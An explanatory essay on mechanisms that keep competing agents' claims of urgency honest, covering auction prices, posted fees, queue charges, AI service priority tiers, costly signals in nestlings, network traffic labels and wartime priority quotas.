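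Where silence can be fatal, a reviewer can reduce agents' fear of penalties by judging a claim on what the agent knew when it made it. A pilot who made an unnecessary "Mayday" call because of a faulty fuel gauge would then face no penalty. The drawback is that establishing what an agent believed is harder than checking a fact such as how much fuel was left. Fear of penalties is also only one reason for claiming too little, and nothing shows that it explains why the crew of Avianca flight 52 failed to declare an emergency.

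## Can a price make claims honest?

A price can make claims honest even when nobody can check them. An agent that has to pay to go first will claim urgency only if going first is worth more to it than the payment. This requires measuring urgency on the same scale as money, so that an agent with urgency 9 is one that would pay up to 9 to get the resource now.

### Paying for the harm done to others

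Under the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* rule, each agent pays what the others lose because it takes part. In 1961, William Vickrey described the simplest case, an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to other joint decisions.

In the running example, the loser would have got the resource if the winner had not taken part, so the winner pays an amount equal to the loser's claim and the loser pays nothing. The table shows an agent's average gain after payment when the higher claim wins and a coin toss breaks ties.

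| Agent's urgency | Its claim | Other claims 1 | Other claims 9 | Other is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The −4 comes from a tie between two claims of 9. The calm agent wins half the time and then pays 9 for something worth 1 to it.

The mechanism is truthful, meaning that honesty is at least as good as lying whatever the other agent claims. This is because an agent's claim affects whether it buys, but not the price. Suppose agents can claim any number and the other agent claims 5. An agent with urgency 7 that tells the truth wins, pays 5 and gains 2, and claiming 100 would gain it no more. An agent with urgency 3 loses if it is honest, and could win only by paying 5 for something worth 3. If winners paid their own claims instead, the agent with urgency 7 would do better to claim just over 5, and agents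 would have to guess one another's claims.

The winner pays an average of 1.5 per meeting, so the agents keep only 3 of the 4.5 in urgency served. A coin toss would have given them the same 3 without any payment, so the operator collects the whole gain from honest claims. Compared with the coin toss, urgent agents do better (6 instead of 4.5) and calm ones do worse (0 instead of 0.5).

Someone can still spend that money, but giving it back to the agents can give them a reason to exaggerate. If the loser received the winner's payment, a calm agent that claimed 8 would collect 8 whenever it met an urgent one. It would average 2, compared with 0.625 for an honest claim. An operator with thousands of users could share the receipts equally among them, because one agent's claim would barely change its own share.

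The rule also works for resources that agents can divide. *Design and Analysis of the Progressive Second Price Auction* (Lazar and Semret, 1998) applies it to network capacity, where each user bids a quantity and a price per unit. Suppose a line has 100 units. User A asks for 60 at a price of 9, B for 60 at 4, and C for 40 at 1. Without A, B and C would both get their full requests. With A, B gets only 40 and C gets nothing. A therefore pays the value of the units B and C lose, which is 20 × 4 + 40 × 1 = 120, or 2 per unit.

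### Posted fees

A simpler method is to charge a fixed fee for every claim of 9, whether or not it wins. Making the higher claim is worth 0.5 to a calm agent and 4.5 to an urgent one, so with any fee between those values, only an urgent agent gains by claiming 9, whatever the other agent claims.

A fee of 1.5 equals the other agent's average loss from the higher claim. Vickrey's rule gives the same figure, since an agent facing an honest opponent pays 1.5 more on average if it claims 9 than if it claims 1. The size of the fee matters if some agents have urgencies between 1 and 9. At a fee of 1.5, an agent claims 9 only if its urgency is above 3, the average urgency of the agent it might displace. At 0.6, even an agent with an urgency of 1.3 would claim 9. However, the lower fee leaves the agents with more money, because they pay a total of 0.3 per meeting instead of 0.75.

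To set the fee, the designer must know roughly how much the agents gain from the resource and how far a high claim raises their chances of getting it, but doesn't need to know which agent is urgent. If the two urgencies were 2 and 18, the workable range would be 1 to 9. With a fee of 0.6, every agent would claim the maximum and pay the fee, and a coin toss would decide who got the resource. With a fee above the range, nobody would claim urgency. Vickrey's rule avoids this problem because the agents' own claims set the price.

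### Charges for a place in the queue

Leonard Kleinrock's *Optimum Bribing for Queue Position* (1967) modelled a queue in which each newcomer offers a payment, then joins behind everyone who paid more and ahead of everyone who paid less. *Truth-Telling in a Priority Pricing Mechanism* (Thami, 2025) traces the study of truthful mechanisms for queues to Robert Dolan, who proposed in 1978 that customers pay for the delay they impose on others.

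Suppose three agents each submit a one-minute job, and each minute of waiting costs them 5, 3 and 1 respectively. The machine runs the jobs in that order, and each agent pays for the delay its job causes the others. The first agent delays the other two by a minute and pays 3 + 1 = 4. The second delays only the third and pays 1, and the third pays nothing. The second agent's total cost is 4, because its own one-minute wait costs 3. If it exaggerated its urgency to go first, it would pay 5 + 1 = 6. If it understated its urgency and went last, it would pay nothing, but its two-minute wait would cost 6.

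When jobs keep arriving, nobody knows at the time of payment which jobs a new job will delay. Haim Mendelson and Seungjin Whang (1990) therefore based their priority prices on the average delay a job causes.

A numerical case shows how to derive such a price. Suppose 0.8 jobs arrive per minute on average, at random, and each takes about a minute. (The calculation uses the standard model of random service times, and the machine never interrupts a job.) A quarter of the jobs are urgent, and a minute's wait costs them 9. It costs the others 1. If the machine is busy for a share ρ of the time and spends a share ρ₁ on urgent jobs, the average waits in minutes are

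urgent: ρ / (1 − ρ₁), calm: ρ / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)).

With ρ = 0.8 and ρ₁ = 0.2, urgent jobs wait 1 minute and non-urgent ones wait 5 minutes. Under first come, first served, every job would wait 4 minutes. Giving urgent jobs priority halves the total cost of waiting, from 9.6 to 4.8 per minute.

A calm job that claims to be urgent saves itself 4 minutes. The machine works no faster, so the other jobs wait 4 minutes longer in total. Differentiating the two formulas shows that urgent jobs wait 0.25 of those minutes and calm jobs 3.75. Since a minute is worth 9 to an urgent job and 1 to a calm job, the harm is 0.25 × 9 + 3.75 × 1 = 6, which is the right surcharge for urgent service. A calm job won't pay 6 to save time worth 4, but an urgent job will, because the same 4 minutes are worth 36 to it.

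Every job also delays others just by joining the queue. The same method gives a basic charge of 21 for a calm job, so the total for an urgent job is 27. The basic charge is meant to discourage jobs that are worth less than the delay they cause.

The surcharge of 6 makes honesty the best choice only if the others are honest. If all jobs claimed urgency, each would wait 4 minutes, and a job that admitted to being calm would wait 20. It would rather pay 6 than wait another 16 minutes, so universal inflation is also an equilibrium. A surcharge between 16 and 28.8 would make honesty the best choice whatever the others did, but it would no longer match the harm.

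### Pricing network traffic

In *Pricing in Computer Networks* (1993), Ron Cocchi, Scott Shenker, Deborah Estrin and Lixia Zhang made an early case for charging different prices for different classes of network service. They simulated several simple networks and found prices at which users of every type of application were more satisfied with the combination of cost and performance than they were under a single price. Users who could tolerate delay benefited from the lower price, and the others benefited from faster service.

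Jeffrey MacKie-Mason and Hal Varian proposed going further by putting a bid in every packet. The sender of a packet that gets through would pay the highest bid among the packets the router drops. Lazar and Semret warn that sorting and billing each packet could take a lot of processing on fast lines.

Shnayder, Hoon and colleagues, in *Truthful Prioritization Schemes for Spectrum Sharing*, also found that such an auction can reward lying when demand varies. In their example, the router can hold one packet at a time. One user wants to send a packet in every period and values each at $3. Another has a single packet worth $2 and keeps resending it until it gets through. If the first user bids honestly for ten periods, it pays $2 each time and gains $10. If it bids low in the first period, the other user's packet goes through. The first user then has no competition and sends nine packets for free,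 gaining $27.

The auction overcharges the honest user because it counts the same delayed packet ten times. To charge for the actual harm, the router would have to know how much the other user still wanted to send. Shnayder and colleagues instead have the router lower a few bids at random and observe how many packets those users still get through. Users pay their full bids but receive a large rebate if the router lowered their bid. Honest bidding is then best on average, whatever the others bid, although a single bill may differ greatly from the harm done.

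### What people do when urgency costs money

Thami tested a posted fee in an online experiment with 696 people in the United States. Participants imagined competing with one other person for two doctor's appointments, one immediate and one the next day. Those with an urgent need earned $10 for the immediate appointment and $5 for the later one. Those with no urgent need earned $3 or $1.50, plus a fixed $7. Everyone knew that a quarter of patients were urgent, and each participant made a choice in both roles. About half of them had to pay $0.75 to tell the receptionist "urgent".

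Participants then chose again. Some knew they would earn extra only if nine of the ten people in their group had been honest in an earlier task, and others only if nine of the ten had lied. This encouraged them to answer as if their group met the condition.

| Participants who gave a false answer | No fee | Fee of $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-urgent patients, first choice | 49.0% | 26.7% |
| Urgent patients, first choice | 3.6% | 6.9% |
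| Non-urgent patients, in an honest group | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Non-urgent patients, in a dishonest group | 46.2% | 35.4% |

The fee cut false claims of urgency by almost half, and a higher fee might have cut them further. Lying raised a non-urgent patient's chance of the better appointment by 50 percentage points, which was worth 0.5 × ($3 − $1.50) = $0.75. The fee was also $0.75, so lying didn't change expected pay, even though the instructions said that honesty would maximise it. Any fee up to $2.50 would still have been worth paying for urgent patients.

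Thami doesn't settle why so many people still lied despite the fee, but suggests studying limits on people's reasoning as one possible reason. Participants adjusted to how honest they expected others to be. Money alone doesn't explain this, because a lie added the same half chance whatever the other person said. The gap between 17.8% and 35.4% is large, but it is less certain that the fee works better among people who expect honesty, because that result was statistically significant in only some of Thami's models.

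Many people were honest without a fee, so a fee only adds an expense for them. Let H and L be the values of the better appointment to an urgent and a non-urgent patient. In Thami's model, the lowest workable fee leaves patients better off than free service only if non-urgent liars make up more than L/(H − L) of everyone. With values of $10 and $3, 57% of non-urgent patients would have to lie, and only 49% did. In the running example, it would be enough for one calm agent in six to lie, because the urgent need is nine times as great as the calm one. The calculation treats the fees as lost to the patients. If they got the money back in equal shares, even a little lying would justify the fee, provided the fee worked.

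### Trading places in a queue

Agents could also pay each other instead of the operator. Gershkov and Schweinzer (2006), in *When queueing is better than push and shove*, study when voluntary trade can put a queue into its most efficient order, where agents with the highest waiting costs go first. The trade must leave no agent worse off on average than in the original queue, and the payments must add up to zero. They prove that trade under these conditions can always produce the efficient order if the original order is random, but never if each agent already has a definite place.

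Suppose two agents need the same resource, and the one that goes second waits one minute. A minute's wait would cost each agent some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Each agent states its cost, the agent with the higher claim goes first, and each pays the other an amount equal to half the square of its own claim. If the other agent is honest, an agent with cost θ that claims x goes first with probability x. The claim therefore saves it θx on average, and it pays x²/2. The difference is greatest at x = θ, so honesty is best when the other agent is honest.

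Both agents gain by joining this scheme if the alternative is a coin toss. The agent that gains least has a cost of 0.5, and the coin toss is worth 0.25 to it while the scheme is worth 0.29.

Now suppose agent A already has first place. If A's cost is 1, its place is worth 1, but the scheme would give it only 0.67, so it needs another 0.33 to join. If B's cost is 0, the scheme is worth 0.17 to B, so B will pay at most that much. Nobody knows their costs in advance, so a fixed payment from B to A would have to satisfy both cases, which is impossible unless an outsider contributes the missing 0.17.

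Gershkov and Schweinzer attribute the difference to property rights. The agent in first place can only sell its place, so it has a reason to exaggerate its waiting cost to get a higher price, while the agent behind it has a reason to understate its own. In a random queue, neither agent knows whether it will buy or sell, and an agent that exaggerates could end up paying too much.

The impossibility applies when waiting costs can take any value in a range. With only two levels of urgency, as in the running example, a fixed price of 5 works perfectly, because an agent with a definite place sells it when it is calm and the other is urgent. When costs range from 0 to 1, a fixed price of 0.5 captures only three quarters of the possible gain. Driverless cars that trade reserved slots at a crossing would face the same limit. An operator could avoid it by making the scheme compulsory, or by asking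 the cars to join before any has a slot and setting the order by lottery if they refuse.

### Faster service from AI companies

Companies that sell access to AI models already charge posted prices for urgency. A customer labels each request, and the label determines the price. As of October 2026, Google's *Priority inference* lists four options for its Gemini models.

| Option | Price compared with Standard | Time to respond |
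|---|---|---|
| Priority | 75% to 100% more | Seconds |
| Standard | Same | Seconds to minutes |
| Flex | 50% less | 1 to 15 minutes (target) |
| Batch | 50% less | Up to 24 hours |

OpenAI's *Fast mode* describes a service, called Priority processing until July 2026, that is up to 2.5 times as fast as Standard and, for the model GPT-5.6 Sol, costs twice as much. In November 2026, a request to this model with 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 1,000 of output cost 6 cents at the Standard rate and 12 cents in Fast mode. If Fast mode cuts the response time from 20 seconds to 8, the customer pays 6 cents more to save 12 seconds, or $18 an hour. That may be worthwhile when an employee is waiting, but not for a job that runs overnight.

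Anthropic has stopped selling its Priority Tier, in which customers committed to a certain capacity for up to a year. Anthropic's *Service tiers* says that only existing commitments continue, alongside Standard and Batch. The company also sells a faster mode for some models, at twice the standard price for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, this runs the same model in a faster configuration, so the surcharge buys faster processing rather than a place ahead of other customers. In Mistral's *Priority Tier*, requests do go ahead of Standard ones when the system is busy, but only for customers with a special entitlement.

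A posted price does not rise when too many customers want fast service at once, so these companies also set limits. By default, Google allows Priority traffic up to 30% of a customer's standard limit. When congestion pushes requests over the limit, Google handles them as Standard and drops the surcharge. OpenAI may do the same if a customer's traffic grows too quickly.

A seller may set the surcharges to bring in the most revenue rather than to match the delay that urgent requests impose on others. Thami cites work by Alex Gershkov and Eyal Winter showing that a monopolist's priority prices can improve efficiency and still leave customers worse off.

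### Wealth, collusion and other people's money

A payment shows how much an agent's owner is willing to spend, which depends on wealth as well as need. Suppose a rich owner pays $2 per unit of urgency and a poor one pays 20 cents. The rich owner's calm agent bids $2 and beats the poor owner's urgent agent, which bids $1.80. Both bids are honest, but the resource goes to the less urgent need. Lazar and Semret mention that a private network could use "funny money" based on quotas instead of real money. Giving every agent the same budget would remove the advantage of wealth.

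Agents can also collude. When two urgent agents meet under Vickrey's rule, the winner pays 9 and gains nothing. If they agree beforehand that one of them will claim 1, the other wins, pays 1 and gains 8. The agent that claims 1 can't profit by breaking the agreement, because claiming 9 would give it only a half chance of winning, at a price of 9. A posted fee of 1.5 makes such agreements harder to sustain, since that agent would gain 0.5 × 9 − 1.5 = 3 by claiming 9 instead.

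Collusion can do more damage when jobs need different amounts of a resource. Suppose an urgent job worth 9 needs two machines, and two calm jobs, each worth 1, need one machine each. If all are honest, the urgent job gets both machines and pays 2. If both calm jobs claim 10, they win and pay nothing, because either one would have beaten the urgent job without the other, so neither appears to do any harm by itself.

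The operator may also cheat. It could invent a losing claim of 8 and charge an urgent winner 8 instead of 1. Shnayder and colleagues propose that a trusted central server collect the payments and share out the revenue, so that an individual seller gains nothing by breaking the rules.

Prices also fail if an agent doesn't care about spending its owner's money. Suppose an agent weights each unit of payment by m, where m = 1 means it cares as much as its owner does. With a fee of 1.5, a calm agent gains 0.5 by lying and counts the cost as 1.5m, so it is honest only if m is above 1/3. The threshold is the same for an agent that cares about the other agent's loss, because the fee equals the average loss. It is also 1/3 under Vickrey's rule if the other agent is honest. An agent whose only goal is to finish on time has m = 0 and will claim 9 at any price.

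Owners can create this problem with a single setting. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says a customer can make Fast mode the default for a whole project, so that its software marks requests as urgent without deciding case by case. OpenAI advises against using the mode for large data-processing jobs, which often don't need the speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its coding tool tells users to switch the mode off when cost matters more than delay. The owner at least gets the bill, and OpenAI's usage dashboard shows how many tokens went through each tier. An owner who sees overnight jobs running in Fast mode can change the default or give the agent a budget.

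## Can urgent service carry a cost other than money?

Urgent service can require an agent to give up time, effort or quality instead of money. Claims are then honest if the sacrifice is worthwhile for an urgent agent but not for a calm one. In the running example, claiming 9 instead of 1 gains a calm agent 0.5 and an urgent agent 4.5. A tedious form would therefore keep claims honest if the burden of filling it in outweighed the calm agent's gain but not the urgent agent's. The form might not deter a program that can complete it in a second, because the burden could be far below 0.5.

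Making agents wait before they may claim urgency can also fail when both the harm from waiting and the benefit of priority are proportional to urgency. Suppose a wait does 0.4 units of harm to a calm agent and 3.6 to an urgent one, and both accept it. A longer wait that does 0.6 and 5.4 units of harm deters both. No length of wait deters only the calm agent. *Optimal Allocation without Transfer Payments* (Chakravarty and Kaplan, 2010) compares how much an agent values the good with how much a unit of effort burdens it. This ratio sets the most effort the agent would make, and here it is the same for both agents. Queueing works better for something like concert tickets, because an hour in the queue isn't a greater burden on people just because they love the band.

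The hours people spend in a queue or on a form benefit nobody, whereas a payment at least goes to someone. Urgent service can instead have a built-in drawback. For example, a connection might have short delays but little capacity. Someone else may then be able to use what the claimant gives up.

### When the cost is wasted

Suppose every claim of 9 in the running example wastes effort worth 0.5, or slightly more. The agents make one such claim every two meetings, so they waste 0.25 per meeting and keep 4.25 of the 4.5 in urgency served, compared with 3 from a coin toss. If each claim wasted more effort, the agents would lose more without their claims becoming any more honest. If each claim wastes 3, they do no better than with a coin toss, and between 3 and 4.5 they do worse, even though every claim is true.

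Whether the burden is worthwhile also depends on the gap between the two needs. If the urgent need were 2 instead of 9, the same burden would leave 1.19 per meeting, less than the 1.25 from a coin toss. When a quarter of needs are urgent, the burden is worthwhile only if an urgent need is more than 2⅓ times as great as a calm one.

The coin toss also does better if each agent's urgency is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent with the higher claim is served but must waste effort equal to the other's claim, which keeps both agents honest as Vickrey's price does. The higher urgency averages 2/3 and the lower 1/3, so the average net benefit is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A coin toss serves an average urgency of 1/2 and wastes no effort. Chakravarty and Kaplan get the same two figures when they compare a lottery with a contest won by the agent that makes the greater effort.

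Hartline and Roughgarden, in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, studied such waste in 2008 with computer systems in mind. A network can delay or drop traffic, and some proposed defences against spam make the sender's computer do pointless calculations. With two agents, making the winner waste an amount equal to the loser's claim leaves them better off than a lottery only if the higher urgency is more than three times the lower. In the running example, this method wastes as much as Vickrey's rule charges, so the agents do no better than with a coin toss. The flat burden of 0.5 wastes only enough to deter a calm agent.

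### When to ignore urgency altogether

Whether honest claims are worth the waste depends on how urgency varies between agents. An agent must never gain by claiming less urgency than it has. If the designer gives agents with urgency u a better chance of winning, it therefore has to leave every agent above u better off too, by reducing the burden on them. Let S(u) be the share of agents with urgency above u, and f(u) the density of agents at u. On average, a win at urgency u leaves the agents as a group with

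S(u) / f(u)

after the wasted effort. If urgency is spread evenly from 0 to 1, this equals 1 − u, so a win at 0.9 leaves 0.1 and a win at 0.2 leaves 0.8. The designer would like to serve the less urgent agent, but then everyone would claim to be calm. The best it can do is give everyone the same chance.

Statisticians call the inverse, f(u)/S(u), the *hazard rate*. Hartline and Roughgarden proved that a lottery is best if the hazard rate rises with urgency, as it does for an even spread or a bell curve. If it falls, which means that most needs are small but a few are enormous, the designer should serve the highest claims and accept the waste. Condorelli (2012) reached a similar result for goods of differing quality in *What money can't buy*, and found that the scarcity of the goods does not affect how the best rule ranks the agents.

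In one of Chakravarty and Kaplan's examples, which has a falling hazard rate, half of the agents value the good at less than 0.83, but one in a hundred values it at more than 18. A contest between two agents yields an average value of 2.67 after subtracting the wasted effort, compared with 2 for a lottery.

Often the best rule combines a lottery with a contest. In another of their examples, a lottery and a contest each leave 0.167, but a contest with a limit on effort leaves 0.184. The top three quarters of agents all make the maximum effort, and a lottery settles ties. In a third example, an agent has to make a minimum effort to get priority, and only the top 9% find this worthwhile. If neither agent makes the effort, a lottery decides.

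Ignoring urgency is riskier when the designer doesn't know how it varies. With one resource and n agents, a lottery may achieve only about 1/n of the highest urgency. Hartline and Roughgarden show that a rule that imposes wasteful burdens can always secure a share on the order of 1/log n. Their results assume that the designer knows how much a given burden hurts each agent. Cavallo objects that the harm from worse service usually depends on the same private needs that the designer is trying to discover.

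### Labels that trade capacity for speed

A voice call sends little data but is disrupted by delay, while a large download needs capacity but can tolerate some delay. A network label that offers less delay in return for less capacity should therefore attract calls but not large downloads.

In *ABE*, Hurley, Le Boudec and colleagues (2001) proposed Alternative Best Effort, in which the sender marks each packet green or blue. A router either sends a green packet within a short fixed time, probably 5 to 20 milliseconds, or drops it. Blue packets may wait longer but are more likely to get through.

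Networks with priority classes have to limit who uses the top label. Hurley and colleagues wanted to avoid such limits, so they required that green traffic, which gets short delays, not hurt blue traffic. Their router works out when each blue packet would have left if all packets had shared one queue, and sends it no later than that. It sends green packets in the time left over. In a simulation with ten green and ten blue senders, no green packet waited at the router for more than 40 milliseconds, but the loss rate for green packets was 5.0%, up from 3.3% with a single ordinary queue. The rate for blue packets fell from 3.2% to 2.5%.

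This protection is less exact for senders that adjust their speed to the network. Many of them send faster when their packets arrive sooner, so choosing green could gain them capacity as well as time. The router estimates the speed of both groups and holds green packets back if green senders are getting too much capacity, but its estimates rely on a guess about how long packets spend on the rest of their route.

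An internet draft by Hurley and others proposed Alternative Best Effort as a standard. The draft was due to expire in May 2001, and the scheme never became a standard.

Twenty-five years later, the Internet Engineering Task Force published a related idea as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track. *A Non-Queue-Building Per-Hop Behavior (NQB PHB) for Differentiated Services* (White, Fossati and Geib, 2026), published on 11 May 2026, defines a label for traffic too light to cause queues, such as voice calls and updates in online games.

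A sender may use the label only for a smooth flow that takes up no more than about 1% of a typical connection, or 500 kilobits per second on a 50-megabit-per-second line. Routers put this traffic in its own queue but give it no priority over ordinary traffic. The standard recommends that this queue hold no more than 10 milliseconds' worth of packets, whereas many ordinary queues hold 100 milliseconds' worth or more.

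On a 50-megabit line, 10 milliseconds of traffic is about 42 full-sized packets. A typical download keeps speeding up until its packets form a queue, so a falsely labeled one would soon exceed this limit. The router would then drop the excess packets or move them to the ordinary queue, from which they might arrive out of order. Either would disrupt the download, so the sender should do better without the label.

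### Does false labelling really not pay?

White and colleagues argue that a sender has little reason to use the label falsely, but this depends on safeguards that their standard does not require. A router must have the separate queue and the shorter limit, but the standard only recommends that it treat the two queues equally, watch for heavy flows, and remove them from the light queue.

Without monitoring for heavy flows, a mislabelled one may build up a queue that stays just within the limit. It then gets a shorter delay while the correctly labelled traffic around it has to wait. It may also gain capacity. Suppose ten downloads share a line, the light queue is empty, and the router offers each queue half of the line. A download that moved to the light queue could get up to half of the capacity instead of a tenth, if it paced its packets well enough to stay within the limit. White and colleagues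 acknowledge that a mislabelled flow is more likely to get more than its fair share if the router reserves too much capacity for the light queue.

Older Wi-Fi equipment is a clearer exception. By default, much of it puts traffic with the new label in the video class, which has priority over ordinary traffic, without checking whether the flow is light. White and colleagues reply that 31 other labels also bring priority on such equipment, and that a cheat would prefer one of those because traffic with the new label might meet a short queue elsewhere on the route. This is a good reason to think the new label adds little to the problem, but a falsely labelled flow still gains priority on those networks. The standard recommends that operators erase the label, or limit its use, before passing traffic to networks that may misinterpret it.

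Unlike a claim of urgency, a claim to be light traffic is easy to check, because a router can count the bytes. But it doesn't show how urgent the traffic is, so a call for an ambulance and a move in a game get the same treatment, and the label doesn't help a hospital that urgently needs a large scan.

### A claim that risks getting nothing

In *Incentive Compatible Two-Tiered Resource Allocation Without Money*, Cavallo (2014) makes agents give up a safe option for a chance at a better one. Suppose there is one fast machine and an unlimited supply of ordinary ones. An ordinary machine is worth 1 to every agent. The fast one is worth at least 1 to each agent, but only that agent knows exactly how much.

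The agent with the highest claim gives up its ordinary machine and enters a draw for the fast one. Its chance of winning is 1 divided by the second-highest claim, and if it loses, it gets nothing. Everyone else gets an ordinary machine.

In Cavallo's example, four agents value the fast machine at 2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2. The first agent wins it with probability 1/1.8, or 56%. That chance is worth 2/1.8 = 1.11 to the agent, slightly more than an ordinary machine. If the second agent exaggerated to get into the draw, it would win with probability 1/2, a chance worth only 0.9 to it. An agent does best by being honest, whatever the others claim, because its own claim determines whether it enters the draw but not its odds of winning.

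The drawback is that the fast machine stands idle 44% of the time. A second version of the mechanism gives most of the unused chance back to the agents, in shares that their own claims can't affect. The table compares the results for these four agents.

| Rule | Chance that the fast machine is idle | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0% | 4.63 |
| Draw for the highest claim | 44% | 4.11 |
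| Draw with unused chances returned | 10% | 4.33 |
| Planner who knows every need | 0% | 5.00 |

Random choice beats both versions here because the four needs are so similar. Cavallo proves that no truthful rule of this kind can beat random choice on average if the hazard rate rises with the value of the fast machine. A lottery beats wasted effort under the same condition.

The draw does better when agents' needs differ widely. Suppose there are two agents, and the fast machine is worth 9 to an urgent agent but only 1 to a calm one, no more than an ordinary machine. With the probabilities of the running example, random choice produces an average total of 4, the draw 5 and an all-knowing planner 5.5. The draw falls 0.5 short of the planner because, when both agents are urgent, the one in the draw gets the fast machine only one time in nine.

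The results are much better if someone else can use the ordinary machine that an agent gives up, because it is then not wasted. For this case, Cavallo describes another mechanism, which sells lottery tickets for the fast machine. It approaches the ideal result as the number of agents grows, provided that the fast machine's possible value has an upper limit.

A designer can also offer agents a choice of lotteries. Honarvar, Krysta and Tang (2026) study positions of varying quality that agents can turn down if they have something better elsewhere. Their designer cares about how many agents accept each position. They find a general condition on the agents' alternatives under which everyone should get the same lottery. When the condition fails, it may be best to offer a menu of different lotteries and let agents choose according to their private situation.

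### Begging chicks

Nestlings compete for food by calling and stretching towards their parents, who can't directly observe how much each chick needs. *Signalling of need by offspring to their parents* (Charles Godfray, 1991) models begging as a costly signal. A given amount of begging costs every chick the same, but extra food does more for a chick in poor condition. In the model's equilibrium, needier chicks beg harder and parents feed them more. A well-fed chick could beg just as hard, but the extra food would not be worth the effort.

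Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, used the Sir Philip Sidney game to show that honest, costly signalling can be stable and still leave both parent and young worse off than if the young never signalled. Similarly, wasted effort can leave agents worse off than a lottery would.

Experiments support the idea that begging influences parents. *Begging affects parental effort in the pied flycatcher* (Ottosson, Bäckman and Smith, 1997) reports that parents brought food more often when recorded begging calls were played at their nests. But *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds* (Caro, Griffin and colleagues, 2016) compared 143 species and found that parents' responses varied with the environment. In good and predictable environments, chicks in worse condition begged more and parents favoured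 them. In poor and unpredictable ones, parents paid less attention to begging and relied more on signs of quality such as size.

Biologists disagree about whether honest signals have to be costly. Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, proposed in 1975, holds that they do. But *The energetic cost of begging in nestling passerines* (McCarty, 1996) found that begging raised a chick's energy use to only about 1.3 times the resting rate. Begging may also harm chicks in other ways, since the noise can attract predators.

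Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, reject Zahavi's principle. They calculated the possible costs of honest signals in several models, including Godfray's, and found that an honest signal can cost the sender nothing or even benefit it, as long as exaggeration is unprofitable. In the running example, an urgent agent could claim 9 at no cost if the same claim cost a calm agent more than 0.5. The label for light traffic works this way when routers enforce it, because a voice call loses almost nothing in a short queue and a download loses a lot.

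The energy that honest chicks spend on begging therefore can't settle the question. A more direct test is to make chicks beg more than they need to. In *A growth cost of begging in captive canary chicks* (Kilner, 2001), some chicks had to beg for longer than their siblings to get the same amount of food, and the chicks that begged for longer gained less weight. *Effects of begging on growth rates of nestling chicks* (Rodríguez-Gironés, Zúñiga and Redondo, 2001) reports that extra begging slowed the growth of magpies but not of ring doves.

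## Can each agent be held to a fixed number of urgent claims?

The United States scheduled its early war production by declared urgency, and by the spring of 1942 the system had broken down. According to *Defensive War*, part of an official history by the US Bureau of the Budget, officials began in the summer of 1940 to give military orders a priority rating of A, B or C, each with ten subdivisions. Factories had to fill higher-rated orders first. When too many orders were rated A, officials introduced finer ratings such as A-1-a, and later AA and AAA.

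People who gave out ratings had little reason to use the top one sparingly. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (*The Paradox of Planning*, 1996) explain that an official who rated every contract A-1 could not be blamed if one ran late. Contractors could also pass ratings on to their suppliers, and tended to mark every order A-1. Some of the pressure came from real need. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Raw Materials Distribution* (January 1943), industries such as the railways had low ratings but could not wait indefinitely, so they pushed for higher ones.

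The ratings determined which order came first but put no limit on how much material the top orders could take. In the first half of 1942, the government placed contracts worth over $100 billion, more than the whole economy had produced in its best previous year. *Defensive War* says a high rating became a "hunting license".

The Controlled Materials Plan, compulsory from July 1943, rationed steel, copper and aluminium by quantity. The War Production Board gave each agency, such as the Navy, a fixed amount for each quarter. The agency divided this among its contractors, who passed numbered allotments on to their suppliers. The Board's text of the *Controlled Materials Plan* required agencies to fit their programmes within their allotments, so an agency that used steel on a minor project had less for a vital one.

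Agencies then exaggerated how much they needed. For the fourth quarter of 1943 they asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply, and the Board allotted 16.9 million. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the agencies naturally overstated their needs because they expected cuts.

Historians disagree about how much the plan achieved. Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, credit it with solving most materials problems by the end of 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reply that by the time the plan became compulsory, munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak and the worst shortages were over. The episode is stronger evidence that unlimited ratings lose their meaning than that allotments fix the problem.

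### Why a quota makes most claims honest

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proved in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* that limiting how often agents can make claims can make those claims nearly honest without payments or audits. Their mechanism links many decisions by requiring each agent's claims to match the known frequency of its real needs. Robert Townsend had noted a special case in 1982, in which someone with a steady income insures someone whose income varies, and the insured person can claim a low income only a limited number of times.

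Suppose the two agents in the running example will meet 40 times, and each knows in advance which meetings will be urgent for it. Since a quarter of needs are urgent, each agent must claim an urgency of 9 in exactly 10 meetings and an urgency of 1 in the other 30. As before, the higher claim wins and a coin toss breaks ties.

If both agents meet their quotas, each wins 20 meetings on average, no matter which meetings it makes its high claims in. Lying can't increase that average. It only changes which meetings the agent is more likely to win. A high claim raises the agent's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, which is worth 4.5 in an urgent meeting and 0.5 in a calm one. Moving a high claim from an urgent meeting to a calm one lowers its expected payoff by 4. This is true whatever the other agent claims, so the best strategy is to be as honest as the quota allows.

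Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a similar result for many other kinds of decisions. The mechanism starts from a rule that is already Pareto-efficient on average, so no change can help one agent without hurting another. If an agent could gain by swapping its claims in two decisions, the swap would hurt nobody, because the other agents would still face the same claims equally often and their average results would stay the same. An agent therefore can't gain from such a swap. The argument assumes that the agent can't predict which decisions the others will use their high claims on.

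With three or more agents, some could coordinate their claims against another. The mechanism therefore checks whether a group's claims coincide with another agent's more often than chance would explain, and replaces suspicious claims with random ones.

### How many conflicts are enough?

A quota forces some false claims because the number of urgent needs rarely matches it. With a quota of 10, an agent with 12 urgent meetings has to claim an urgency of 1 in two of them, and an agent with 8 has to claim an urgency of 9 in two calm meetings. Over 40 meetings, the number of urgent needs differs from 10 by 2.17 on average, so 5.4% of claims are false.

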